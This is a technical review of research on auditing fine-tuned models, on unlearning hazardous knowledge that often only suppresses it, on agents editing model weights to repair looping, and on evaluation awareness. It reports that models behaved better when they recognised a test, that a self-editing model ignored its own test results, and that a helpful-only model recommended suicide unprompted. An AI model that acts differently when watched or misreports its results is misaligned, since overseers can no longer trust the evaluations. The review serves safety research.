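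$$a'w' - aw = (a'-a)\,w + a'(w'-w)$$

Fine-tuning can scale a neuron's existing output up or down, and it can also add something new to that output. If the change is mostly scaling, an auditor can interpret the neuron in the base model and use the same label for the fine-tuned one. The persona account also suggests that fine-tuning will reuse what the model already has, because on that account training strengthens characters the model has already learned.

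Shone and Dunlap used these comparisons to build auditing methods that work from the weights, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is better evidence about unforeseen changes than a persona vector gives, because the auditor does not need to name the trait first. But the methods still examine a finished model. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own work, noting that the training was short and narrow, that misalignment was therefore probably one of the largest changes in the model, and that they already knew it was there. Ordinary post-training is longer and changes many things at once.

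The same researchers found one behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Their helpful-only GPT-4o, an internal version that OpenAI used for evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text made this more common. That text would have passed a screen for malicious advice and probably would have scored low for "evil".

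## Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers also fine-tune language models to remove knowledge, which is called unlearning. They train a model until it fails on a forbidden subject, such as biological weapons, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Either goal is trivial alone, since randomizing the model's weights would make it fail on the subject and leaving the model unchanged would preserve its abilities. Researchers therefore report two scores, one for the forbidden subject and one for everything else.

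For the first of these scores, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and a consortium of academics and consultants filtered out sensitive information before releasing them. The paper also introduces RMU, an unlearning method that works on the model's activations. RMU lowered scores on these questions while preserving general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science.

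In outline, a method of this kind takes a copy of the model and trains it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\lVert h(x) - c\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

$h(x)$ is the copy's activation at some layer on the text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's. $F$ is a set of texts on the forbidden subject, $R$ is a set of harmless texts, $c$ is a meaningless vector, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations on forbidden texts toward $c$, and the second keeps the activations on harmless texts close to the original model's. Neither term refers to any particular fact, so a model could bring both close to zero by recognising the subject and replacing its activations with $c$ whenever it comes up, with every fact still in its weights.

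### Absent or unexpressed

A model may therefore score low on the forbidden subject either because the facts are gone or because something stops it from using them. Both cases look the same on the benchmark, but in the second, a later edit could bring the facts back. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

Further training can show whether unlearning removed facts from a model or only suppressed them. Researchers train the unlearned model on text that neither contains the facts nor allows anyone to deduce them, then ask it about them. If the facts were gone, the model would have to guess, so if it answers well, it must have had them all along. Deeb and Roger ran a test like this in 2024. Accuracy on the supposedly deleted facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), on the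 Chinese news site 凤凰网.

A figure like this gives some credit for guessing. With $A_0$ for the accuracy before unlearning, $A_r$ for the accuracy after the further training and $g$ for the accuracy of a guess, the share of knowledge that came back is roughly

$$\rho = \frac{A_r - g}{A_0 - g}$$

If the questions had four options and the original model got 60 per cent of them right, 88 per cent of that would be 52.8 per cent, and $\rho$ would be 0.79. A model that knew nothing would get 25 per cent right by guessing, which is 42 per cent of the original accuracy. The cleanest comparison is with a model that never learned the facts and gets the same further training, because this also accounts for any facts the training accidentally teaches.

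As with any behavioural test, a failed attempt does not prove that the facts are gone.

Apparently forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. In a controlled study at Microsoft, standard tests suggested that models had forgotten what they were told to forget, but researchers recovered some of it by varying the questions and choosing their prompts strategically (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, 2026). A behavioural test can therefore miss knowledge that another behavioural test finds. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, though the typical figure may be a good deal lower.

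### Editing where the model looks a fact up

If unlearning often leaves the facts in place, a natural remedy is to find where the model stores them and train only those parts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the usual localisation methods identify the wrong components. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so it tends to score components that turn a fact into an answer above those that supply the fact.

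Their picture of recall has two stages. Early on, some MLP layers look up the athlete's name and add his sport to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and write it in whatever form the prompt calls for. In a simplified notation,

$$m = \mathrm{lookup}(\text{athlete}), \qquad y_A = e_A(m), \qquad y_B = e_B(m)$$

where $m$ is the information about the sport, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the extraction steps for two kinds of prompt, say completing a sentence and picking an option from a list. Changing $e_A$ alone alters the completed sentence but leaves $y_B$ correct, and further training can repair $e_A$ because $m$ is intact. Changing the lookup alters both answers. So the picture makes a forecast about edited models: an edit to the lookup should carry over to new formats and be harder to undo.

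Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. This method does not work for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few classes, so there they first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, and then the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components.

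They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes, updating only the selected components. The loss had three parts, for giving the new answer, keeping the other athletes' sports and predicting ordinary text:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The controls are unusually thorough. The lookup, causal-tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable weights, and Guo and colleagues also trained all MLP layers, randomly chosen MLP layers, and the whole model. The MLP-only controls matter because the lookup selection contains only MLP layers, so any advantage it had might have come from leaving the attention weights unchanged.

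On multiple-choice questions, which the training had not used, only the lookup edits carried over usefully. They led the other methods by more than 40 per cent in how often the model picked the new answer. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and did slightly less damage to similar facts.

The difference persisted through later training. Guo and colleagues trained the edited models further, then tested them only on athletes whose true sport that training had not revealed. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. Restricting the causal-tracing edits to MLP layers did not prevent the recovery, so the lookup edits' advantage can't be explained by their leaving attention unchanged. Some of the recovered answers may have been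 lucky guesses, since there were only three sports to choose from.

Probes gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. In models edited at the layers identified by causal tracing, the probes read the true sport from early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100 per cent, although the models now named a different sport. In models with lookup edits, the probes found the true sport least often. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the layers for the lookup edits. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have this problem.

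The choice of location mattered less in other tasks. When the researchers edited every athlete in one sport at once, most choices did about equally well. The retraining test could not separate the methods on this task because relearning was too easy. A model that relearns that some of the athletes play basketball can reasonably infer that the others do too. On CounterFact it was too hard for every method. The contrast between 63 and 20 per cent therefore comes from a single task.

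### Whether the chosen weights matter

*LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a testbed for localised unlearning, cites work by Hase and colleagues as showing the opposite, namely that when unlearning or editing succeeds, the success does not come from targeting the parameters that a localisation method picked. Guo and colleagues agree about the methods in question, despite the apparent contradiction. In their experiments, edits guided by causal tracing and related methods often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. They claim that a different kind of localisation helps, one based on what a component contributes to the intermediate result.

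The two positions also depend on how one defines success. If success means giving the desired answer to the prompt used in training, editing any of many sets of weights can achieve it, as with ROME. The location of the edit can matter only for behavior the training did not specify, such as the answer in another format or after later training. Lookup edits stood out on those tests.

The lookup result is therefore one of the few cases in which a proposed mechanism predicted something about edited models that the usual localisation methods had not. But it concerns short facts with a single answer, and hazardous knowledge is seldom like that. Knowing how to attack a computer system involves many facts and skills, most of them with harmless uses, and there may be no single stage at which the model looks them all up. Earlier evidence for localised unlearning is no better suited to the question.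 *SIMU* (2025) notes that most of it comes from models such as BERT, which fill in masked words, and that researchers have hardly explored whether it transfers to models that write text from left to right.

Every comparison of this sort is also difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Grading one attribution method against another only shows whether the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before the model is trained on the data. Researchers can then check whether a localisation method finds that location and whether an unlearning method targets it.

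### Twenty-three models that seemed to have forgotten

Shone and Dunlap, whose auditing work compares single neurons before and after fine-tuning, also examined models that had gone through unlearning. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, they tested 23 publicly available versions of models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

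The unlearning had worked by the benchmark's measure. Accuracy had dropped towards chance, and 凤凰网 reports that some models scored close to 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four options would give. General performance had held up, so an engineer with only these two scores would have approved the models.

Shone and Dunlap then rescored the same questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

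This second measurement is also behavioural, because it uses only the model's output probabilities. The low score came from a poor choice of test, and a better test showed this without examining the model's internals. The gap plausibly arises because, to choose a letter, the model must weigh the options and then match its choice to a label. Noise could disrupt those steps while leaving a simpler association between question and answer intact. Ranking the right answer highly also demonstrates only modest knowledge. As Infobae points out, the study did not measure whether these models could help anyone carry out an attack.

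The internal analysis also described how the scores had fallen. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor triggered by the subject itself. The normalisation formula implies that such a large output would also shrink everything else the next layer reads.

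With four other unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model instead seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. According to 凤凰网, neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, or several hundred times with TAR. The damage therefore spread to text on other subjects.

| | Methods that scored best on the standard test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR |
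|---|---|---|
| Neurons that grow more active | Ones that respond to cybersecurity text | Ones already active on all text |
| Increase | 20 to 100 times | 3 to 50 times, hundreds with TAR |
| Apparent effect on the answer | Noise disrupts the calculation | Late layers suppress it |
| Text affected | Mostly cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and other text |

These descriptions of activity alone would not show that the neurons caused the low scores, so Shone and Dunlap returned some neurons to their state before unlearning. In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In models made with two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, undoing one internal effect of the unlearning raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84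 per cent.

The usual objection, that an optimiser can make random components work as well, has less force here because Shone and Dunlap only restored the neurons' old values and did not train them to produce correct answers. The few dozen neurons are also unlikely to have held the missing facts themselves. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If so, the other neurons had held most of what the models needed for those answers all along, and the benchmark score had fallen even though the stored facts were largely unchanged.

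### Why the best scores may come from a switch

The way researchers test unlearning may favour this outcome. A method trains the model on a limited set of texts, but the benchmark covers the whole subject. If the method deleted only the facts in those texts, the model would keep its other cybersecurity knowledge and its score would stay high. A switch that responds to anything about cybersecurity lowers the score on every question. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that really erased the information might do badly on current tests, and that a trained model may be unable to forget completely what was not on the list of things to delete.

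Knowledge on different subjects also shares components. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the model recalls a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the first fact would presumably weaken the second. A switch avoids this side effect because it leaves the neuron intact and acts only when the text is about cybersecurity, which makes it attractive by both standard scores.

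A mechanism that responds to a subject is at least easy to detect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that works from a fine-tuned model's parameters, without any examples of what the fine-tuning was for. It recognised a median of 91.0 per cent of queries about unlearned content and 99.8 per cent of uses of a backdoor, with few false alarms. Detecting both in the same way fits the comparison between unlearning and backdoors. It does not show that the model still has the unlearned knowledge, because a model could in principle recognise a subject it knows nothing about. The monitor is useful to a company that runs the model itself, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it off.

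### Training knowledge into removable parts

Shone and Dunlap suggest separating dangerous information while the model is being trained. In the simplest version of this idea, each block gets an extra module for every hazardous category $c$:

$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(u) + \sum_c m_c\,\mathrm{MLP}_c(u)$$

where $u$ is the normalised stream and $m_c$ is 1 or 0. Texts in category $c$ update only the module $\mathrm{MLP}_c$, and all other texts update the rest of the network. Before release, the developer sets $m_c$ to 0 and deletes the module. Nobody has to search for the knowledge, because the training rule decided where it would go.

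The company AE Studio developed such a method, called GRAM, with Anthropic, and says the method keeps categories of knowledge such as advanced virology and cyberattack techniques in separate modules (AE Studio, 2026). In the company's tests, one model trained this way matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size tried. Presumably each of the separate models was trained without some of the hazardous data. If so, a developer could train one model and release different versions of it to different users.

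AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, also says that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the removed information, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. If true, this would be a much stronger result than any reported for unlearning after training. But the claim comes from a press release by one of the developers, which gives no figure for how much of the information returned. Removal cannot stop someone who already has the hazardous material from teaching it to the model. At best, the model relearns the material no faster than a model trained without it would learn it.

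The method's training rule also creates weaknesses. If the developer fails to label a hazardous text, that text will update the main network, and deleting the module won't remove what the model learned from it. Some hazardous conclusions may also follow from harmless facts that the model is supposed to keep. Since the separation happens during pre-training, the method can't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

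## Repairing a looping model by editing its weights

Weight edits can also repair a model that fails at tasks it can do. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and only 7.9 per cent were correct.

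In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair this fault by editing Qwen's weights directly, without gradients. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, uses the term "weight-space programming" for having a general-purpose language model read, edit or write the weights of another network. They describe the results as early. The follow-up studies are recent preprints, and many of the experiments had only one or a few runs, so the findings below are provisional.

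### How Astra edited Qwen

According to the Chinese news site IT之家, Astra worked in a Python environment where it could read and change Qwen's weights. It had practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Each time it checked how Qwen behaved, it used one of its 50 requests. Of the first 96 test answers, 85 reached the token limit.

Salloum and Ali (2026) examined the released logs in *Tree-Ising* and report that each of the fifty requests could return up to 512 answers, or measurements on up to 1,024 given texts. Astra found a direction $u$ in the residual stream that was active while Qwen looped, and traced it to the outputs of the MLP layers in blocks 15 and 19. In each of these layers, Astra changed 64 of the 3,584 columns of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of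 the model.

Let $a_j$ be the gated activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its column. Subtracting a multiple $c_j$ of $u$ from each column in the chosen set $S$ changes the layer's output to

$$\sum_j a_j w_j - \Big(\sum_{j\in S} c_j a_j\Big)\,u$$

This edit steers against $u$ by an amount that depends on how active the 64 neurons are. If those neurons are inactive on ordinary text, the edit does little there. As with ROME, an engineer can calculate the shift in the edited layer's output exactly, but she can't tell from that whether an answer of several thousand tokens will end.

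| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The text-generation settings were the same before and after the edit, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The mathematics score rose mostly because more answers finished. After the edit, 66.9 per cent of MATH-500 answers finished, and at most 72 per cent of those can have been right. Before the edit, only about 7 per cent finished, so the score could hardly have been much higher, however good the reasoning was.

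The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. The model made ordinary arithmetic and algebra errors, which had no single local cause that an edit could fix. The researchers concluded that weight-space programming can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not be able to create an ability it lacks.

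Here, an engineer seems able to tell in advance which of these cases she faces by counting the answers that hit the token limit, without looking at the weights. Agents are not yet good at making this distinction. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several agents on 42 tasks and found that they could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one. The agents also failed to patch language models, so the Qwen repair may not be typical of what agents can do.

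### Diagnosis or trial and error

Astra could have raised the score sixfold without understanding the fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search, and Astra's working conditions allowed for both search and understanding. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives Astra the same number of requests to edit Qwen models with 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters. It describes a cycle in which the agent examines the model, writes an edit, evaluates it and uses the result to write the next one. An agent can repeat this cycle without ever predicting what an edit will do.

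The successful run took 158 turns and 15.6 hours. Earlier runs with 10 and 25 requests produced no working repair. It is unclear from these totals how many different edits Astra tried or what it expected from each. But it had at most 50 requests for testing them, and it used some of those to compare looping answers with successful ones. Qwen's 24 layers form 276 possible pairs, and each pair also requires a choice of columns and dose. So either the internal measurements narrowed the search, or many pairs would have worked.

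MATH-500 was held out in the sense that the practice problems came from elsewhere. Astra presumably chose its final edit by how well Qwen did on the practice problems. If so, the deciding evidence was Qwen's behaviour rather than the diagnosis.

The symptom was also known beforehand, since Qwen's documentation warns that the smallest models are prone to loops. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggests that Astra probably has these abilities only because it learned from people's earlier experiments of the same kind. Finding a direction by contrast and subtracting it is a standard method in interpretability, and an agent could follow it without understanding loops deeply.

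Agents can't yet do much of this from the weights alone. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the MIT work on small networks. Astra named the game a network played in all 12 cases, but fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. On three new games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In all 10 runs, it also picked out a language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. Goworek and colleagues also report two objections from other researchers about the Qwen edit. Matthew Honnibal pointed out that Astra had needed Python and runs of the model, so it had not simply read the weights. Pyke found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

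### The same two layers without an agent

Salloum and Ali turned Astra's diagnosis into a fixed procedure. They collected four averages of the residual stream from the unedited model's own answers, and combined them into one direction:

$$u \propto u_{\mathrm{loop}} - \tfrac12\,u_{\mathrm{end}}$$

$u_{\mathrm{loop}}$ is the average on repeating text minus the average on productive text. $u_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the average over the last 64 tokens of reasoning in correct answers minus the average over the earlier tokens. Reducing a layer's output along $u$ should weaken the loop and make the model more likely to conclude.

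They then scored each layer $\ell$ by how much more its MLP writes along $u$ when the model is looping:

$$s_\ell = u\cdot\big(\bar m_{\ell,\mathrm{loop}} - \bar m_{\ell,\mathrm{productive}}\big)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average output of the MLP. Layers 15, 19 and 23 stood out, and leaving out 23, the final layer, gives Astra's choice. But Salloum and Ali made the rule about the final layer after seeing the scores. All three layers also belong to the six with full attention (the rest use a cheaper kind), so the scan may partly be detecting the model's layout. A first-order estimate of what would happen if each MLP's output were removed ranked four other layers highest.

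With the layers fixed, an optimiser chose weight changes that push against $u$ on looping text and disturb the output on productive text as little as possible. Salloum and Ali tested this edit and Astra's in the same way. Theirs scored 54.6 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 51.7 for Astra's, and let more answers finish.

Salloum and Ali's procedure, which builds on the diagnosis, takes 4 requests and 31 minutes and costs about 90 cents, whereas Astra's run cost about $312. They stress that this compares applying a recipe with discovering one, because they designed theirs after reading Astra's logs and used Astra's edit to set the dose. They then applied the recipe to Qwen3.5-2B, for which they had no earlier edit to copy. The scan picked layers 15 and 19 again, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.6 to 69.4 per cent. This counts as a prediction about a second model, though a closely related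 one.

The paper's other tests suggest that a loop direction in two layers doesn't fully explain the repair. On 128 practice problems, the model edited using $u_{\mathrm{loop}}$ alone scored 43.8 per cent, and 53.1 per cent of its answers still hit the limit. Adding the direction for concluding raised the score to 57.0 per cent and lowered the share that hit the limit to 22.7 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the difference between them is probably real.

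The size of the edit also matters. Salloum and Ali aimed for 1.6 times Astra's dose, which came to 6.7 times layer 15's own output along $u$ on looping text and 6.1 times layer 19's. Astra's dose was therefore about four times each layer's output, whereas a dose equal to the output would have cancelled it. If that output pointed towards looping, as the scan suggests, Astra reversed it and made it about three times as strong. An edit that large could also outweigh loop signals from other layers, so its success is weak evidence that the loop starts in layers 15 and 19.

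### Other edits that stop the loop

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with grading rules fixed in advance. Claude edited the output end of the network, rescaling the final normalisation and the logits of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. It left layers 15 and 19 unchanged.

Rescaling the final normalisation changes the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. If an edit multiplies the scale factors $g$ by $s$, it multiplies every logit by $s$, and at temperature $T$

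$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s\,\ell}{T}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell}{T/s}\right)$$

With $s = 0.5$, a temperature of 0.6 acts like 1.2. The model then picks less likely tokens more often, which can break a repetition.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Where | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the MIT group reported | | 7.9% |
| None, as Kundu measured | | 6.7% |
| Astra, as the MIT group reported | MLP layers 15 and 19 | 48.1% |
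| Astra, rerun by Salloum and Ali | MLP layers 15 and 19 | 51.7% |
| Salloum and Ali | MLP layers 15 and 19 | 54.6% |
| Claude, 10 requests | Output end | 51.4% |
| Claude, 25 requests | Output end | 55.2% |
| Claude, 50 requests | Output end | 58.1% |
| Claude's rescaled normalisation alone | Output end | 20.9–22.1% |

The higher temperature accounts for about a third of Claude's gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of its gain on IFEval, where the score rose from 22.2 to 54.2 per cent. Kundu also found no benefit from editing Gemma, whose score changed by −0.8 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

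Claude reached about the same result with 10 requests as Astra had with 50, and without the loop direction, so Qwen can be repaired without finding layers 15 and 19. The comparison doesn't show which agent is better, because they are different models with few runs each. The same temperature control would be worth running on Astra's edit, because a large addition to the residual stream may also make the model's choices more random through the final normalisation.

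*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find tiny edits that stop a small model's thinking loops, and that these edits complement a frontier model's weight edit. The experiments cost about $49 in total.

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports another location for the loops in the same model. Several copies of Astra, each starting from the original weights, worked independently to repair the 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5, which also loop on questions about images. In both models, they traced the loops to the outputs of attention in the middle layers. In the smaller model, removing the identified directions more strongly eliminated more loops, and amplifying them added loops. This is better evidence of a cause than a single successful edit, because the number of loops changed with the strength of the directions, whether they were weakened or amplified.

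Although the MIT edit to the MLP layers was made using only text, it also helped with images. It raised the small model's average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 48.2 to 55.0 per cent. The best remedy that left the weights unchanged, cutting the reasoning short and prompting the model for an answer, reached 53.5 per cent. Further editing after the MIT edit raised accuracy to 56.1 per cent.

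These findings are compatible if several components keep a loop going. Attention can copy the repeated text, the MLP layers can reinforce the signal to continue, and the output end turns that signal into the next repeated word, which then becomes part of the model's input. Weakening any one of these steps may be enough to break the loop. An engineer could therefore diagnose one component's role correctly and still repair the model by editing a different one.

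### Telling a repair from noise

The MIT agent had to judge its own edits from a limited number of answers, and small gains are hard to see in such samples. The usual remedy is a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same $m$ problems with the same random seeds. If $d_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers to problem $i$, the estimated gain and its standard error are

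$$\hat\delta = \frac1m\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\hat\delta)^2}$$

Suppose an edit corrects 30 of 256 answers and breaks 20. Accuracy rises by 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be chance. If the same edit stops 100 loops and starts 10, the share of looping answers falls by 35 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is too large a drop to be chance.

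Fan and colleagues built *Keel* around this difference. They gave each agent a summary of the model's failures, including how many answers hit the limit and how many of those ended in repetition, and asked it to reduce the cut-off answers without significantly lowering accuracy. Agents given no summary and asked only to raise accuracy mostly ended without an edit. Those agents also had 25 requests instead of 40, so the missing summary may not fully explain this result. The summary described only the model's behaviour, so the agent still had to find the cause of the failures.

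Fan and colleagues, rather than the agents, chose the winning edit. They scored each agent's final edit on 1,000 questions that none of the agents had seen, then kept the most accurate of the edits that clearly reduced cut-off answers and improved accuracy. They did this because one session can produce a working repair while another session on the same task produces none.

In a related preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models edit themselves. The models could examine their own weights, hidden states and graded answers, and make up to 20 requests to run themselves. The researchers barred changes to the final normalisation and edits that only rescale a whole matrix, because these would act like a change of temperature. In the main experiment, the software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then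 decided whether to submit it.

In five of the first eight sessions, the 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed itself, tested an edit and then withdrew it. Two of the three edits it submitted clearly helped, and the better one raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

In a session on its own weights, the 9B version ran 18 tests but ignored the results and submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. The 4B version withdrew edits that had reduced its accuracy to zero in tests, and the 2B version made no edits.

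### Faults with a known cause

Nobody can check whether a diagnosis of Qwen's loops is right, but researchers can check a diagnosis of a fault they planted. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted errors in vision models and gave the models to Claude Opus 5.5. The errors were of the kind that occur when engineers move a model to another system, such as colours in the wrong order or filters stored back to front. After the first round of experiments, they told Claude in its instructions that there might be no fault.

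Many of these faults undo themselves when applied twice. If $\theta'$ are the faulty weights and $\phi$ is the operation that flips a filter, the exact repair is

$$\Delta = \phi(\theta') - \theta'$$

so naming the fault and the affected layer determines the edit. With a correct diagnosis, Claude repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs, which means it recovered at least 80 per cent of the lost score. With a wrong one it repaired none of 13. It never edited any of the 21 models that had no fault.

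This is the closest link between diagnosis and repair in any of these studies, but it is not entirely clear that the diagnosis led to the repair. Claude submitted both together after up to 50 runs of the model, so it could have inferred the fault from an edit that worked. Claude could also locate some faults without reliably repairing them. When Li and colleagues shuffled the 256 input channels of a layer, Claude could find the layer but could not reliably recover the channels' order.

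They then tested whether a fixed script could make the same repairs. They wrote the script afterwards, knowing the types of fault and the agent's own solutions, and it repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, compared with 33 for the agent. On five types of fault that the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The agent was therefore useful for diagnosing faults that nobody had anticipated, while a script does nearly as well once someone has identified the type of fault.

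A script may be enough to make the most striking repair in the self-editing study. The experimenters took a copy of the 27B model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise. The intact model then brought the copy's accuracy on unseen image tasks back to 83 per cent of normal. The noise was 200 times as large as the ordinary weights, so the damaged rows would stand out by their length alone. Li and colleagues used a script that sets unusually long rows to zero to repair a similar fault in their own vision models, and recovered between 94 and 100 per cent of the lost score. Nobody has shown that this would work equally well on the language model.

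### Giving the agent more of the explanation

The most direct way to measure what a diagnosis adds is to give some agents more information than others. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) did this with OmniLearned, a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Adding one photon with a thousandth of a jet's momentum should hardly affect the classification, but it cut the share of W-boson jets that the classifier accepted from 80 to 54 per cent.

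They diagnosed this flaw before any agent edited the model. In one attention head, the tokens that summarise the jet placed an average of 57 per cent of their attention on the added photon. Restoring that head's output to its value on the clean jet removed 58 per cent of the change in the classifier's score, and two other heads accounted for most of the rest. The flaw came from the training data. Two of the data sets had different lower limits for recording particles, so the model could use a very faint neutral particle to identify which data set a jet came from. Adding the photon reduced the model's confidence that a jet belonged to its true data set from 99 to 1.5 per cent. An earlier model trained on only one of the data sets did not have the flaw.

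The agents could make up to 50 requests and did better when they had more information about the behaviour they had to correct. Explanation therefore helped, though information about the behaviour doesn't necessarily identify the heads responsible for it. Removing three sparse-autoencoder directions also worked. Both methods eliminated nearly all of the looping while changing few weights and left the model's other responses almost unchanged.

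Because the flaw was in a representation that all of the model's tasks share, the diagnosis also implied that a repair made there for one task should carry over to others. The repair did carry over to every other type of jet tested, to the part of the model that generates jets, and to a new component that predicts a jet's mass. Fine-tuning with small adapters in the shared attention modules transferred as well. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole body and the classifier, they removed most of the flaw but more than halved the model's response to real physical differences between jets. Knowing where the flaw was may therefore have helped them avoid an off-target effect, although the better version also restricted how much the weights could change.

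## Testing models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a comparison of a model's test scores before and after an edit, because the model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Let $p$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, $m_T$ its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, and $m_R$ its rate on the others. The measured rate is

$$m = p\,m_T + (1-p)\,m_R$$

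Suppose the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it thinks it is being tested ($m_T$) and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't ($m_R$). An edit that raises its chance of recognising a test ($p$) from 0.2 to 0.8, and changes nothing else, lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour from 8.2 to 2.8 per cent. With real users, the model still misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, assuming it never mistakes them for a test.

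Developers already face this problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Simon Willison quotes the reason from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. Haiku had often written that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it recognised them even when it did not say so.

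### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

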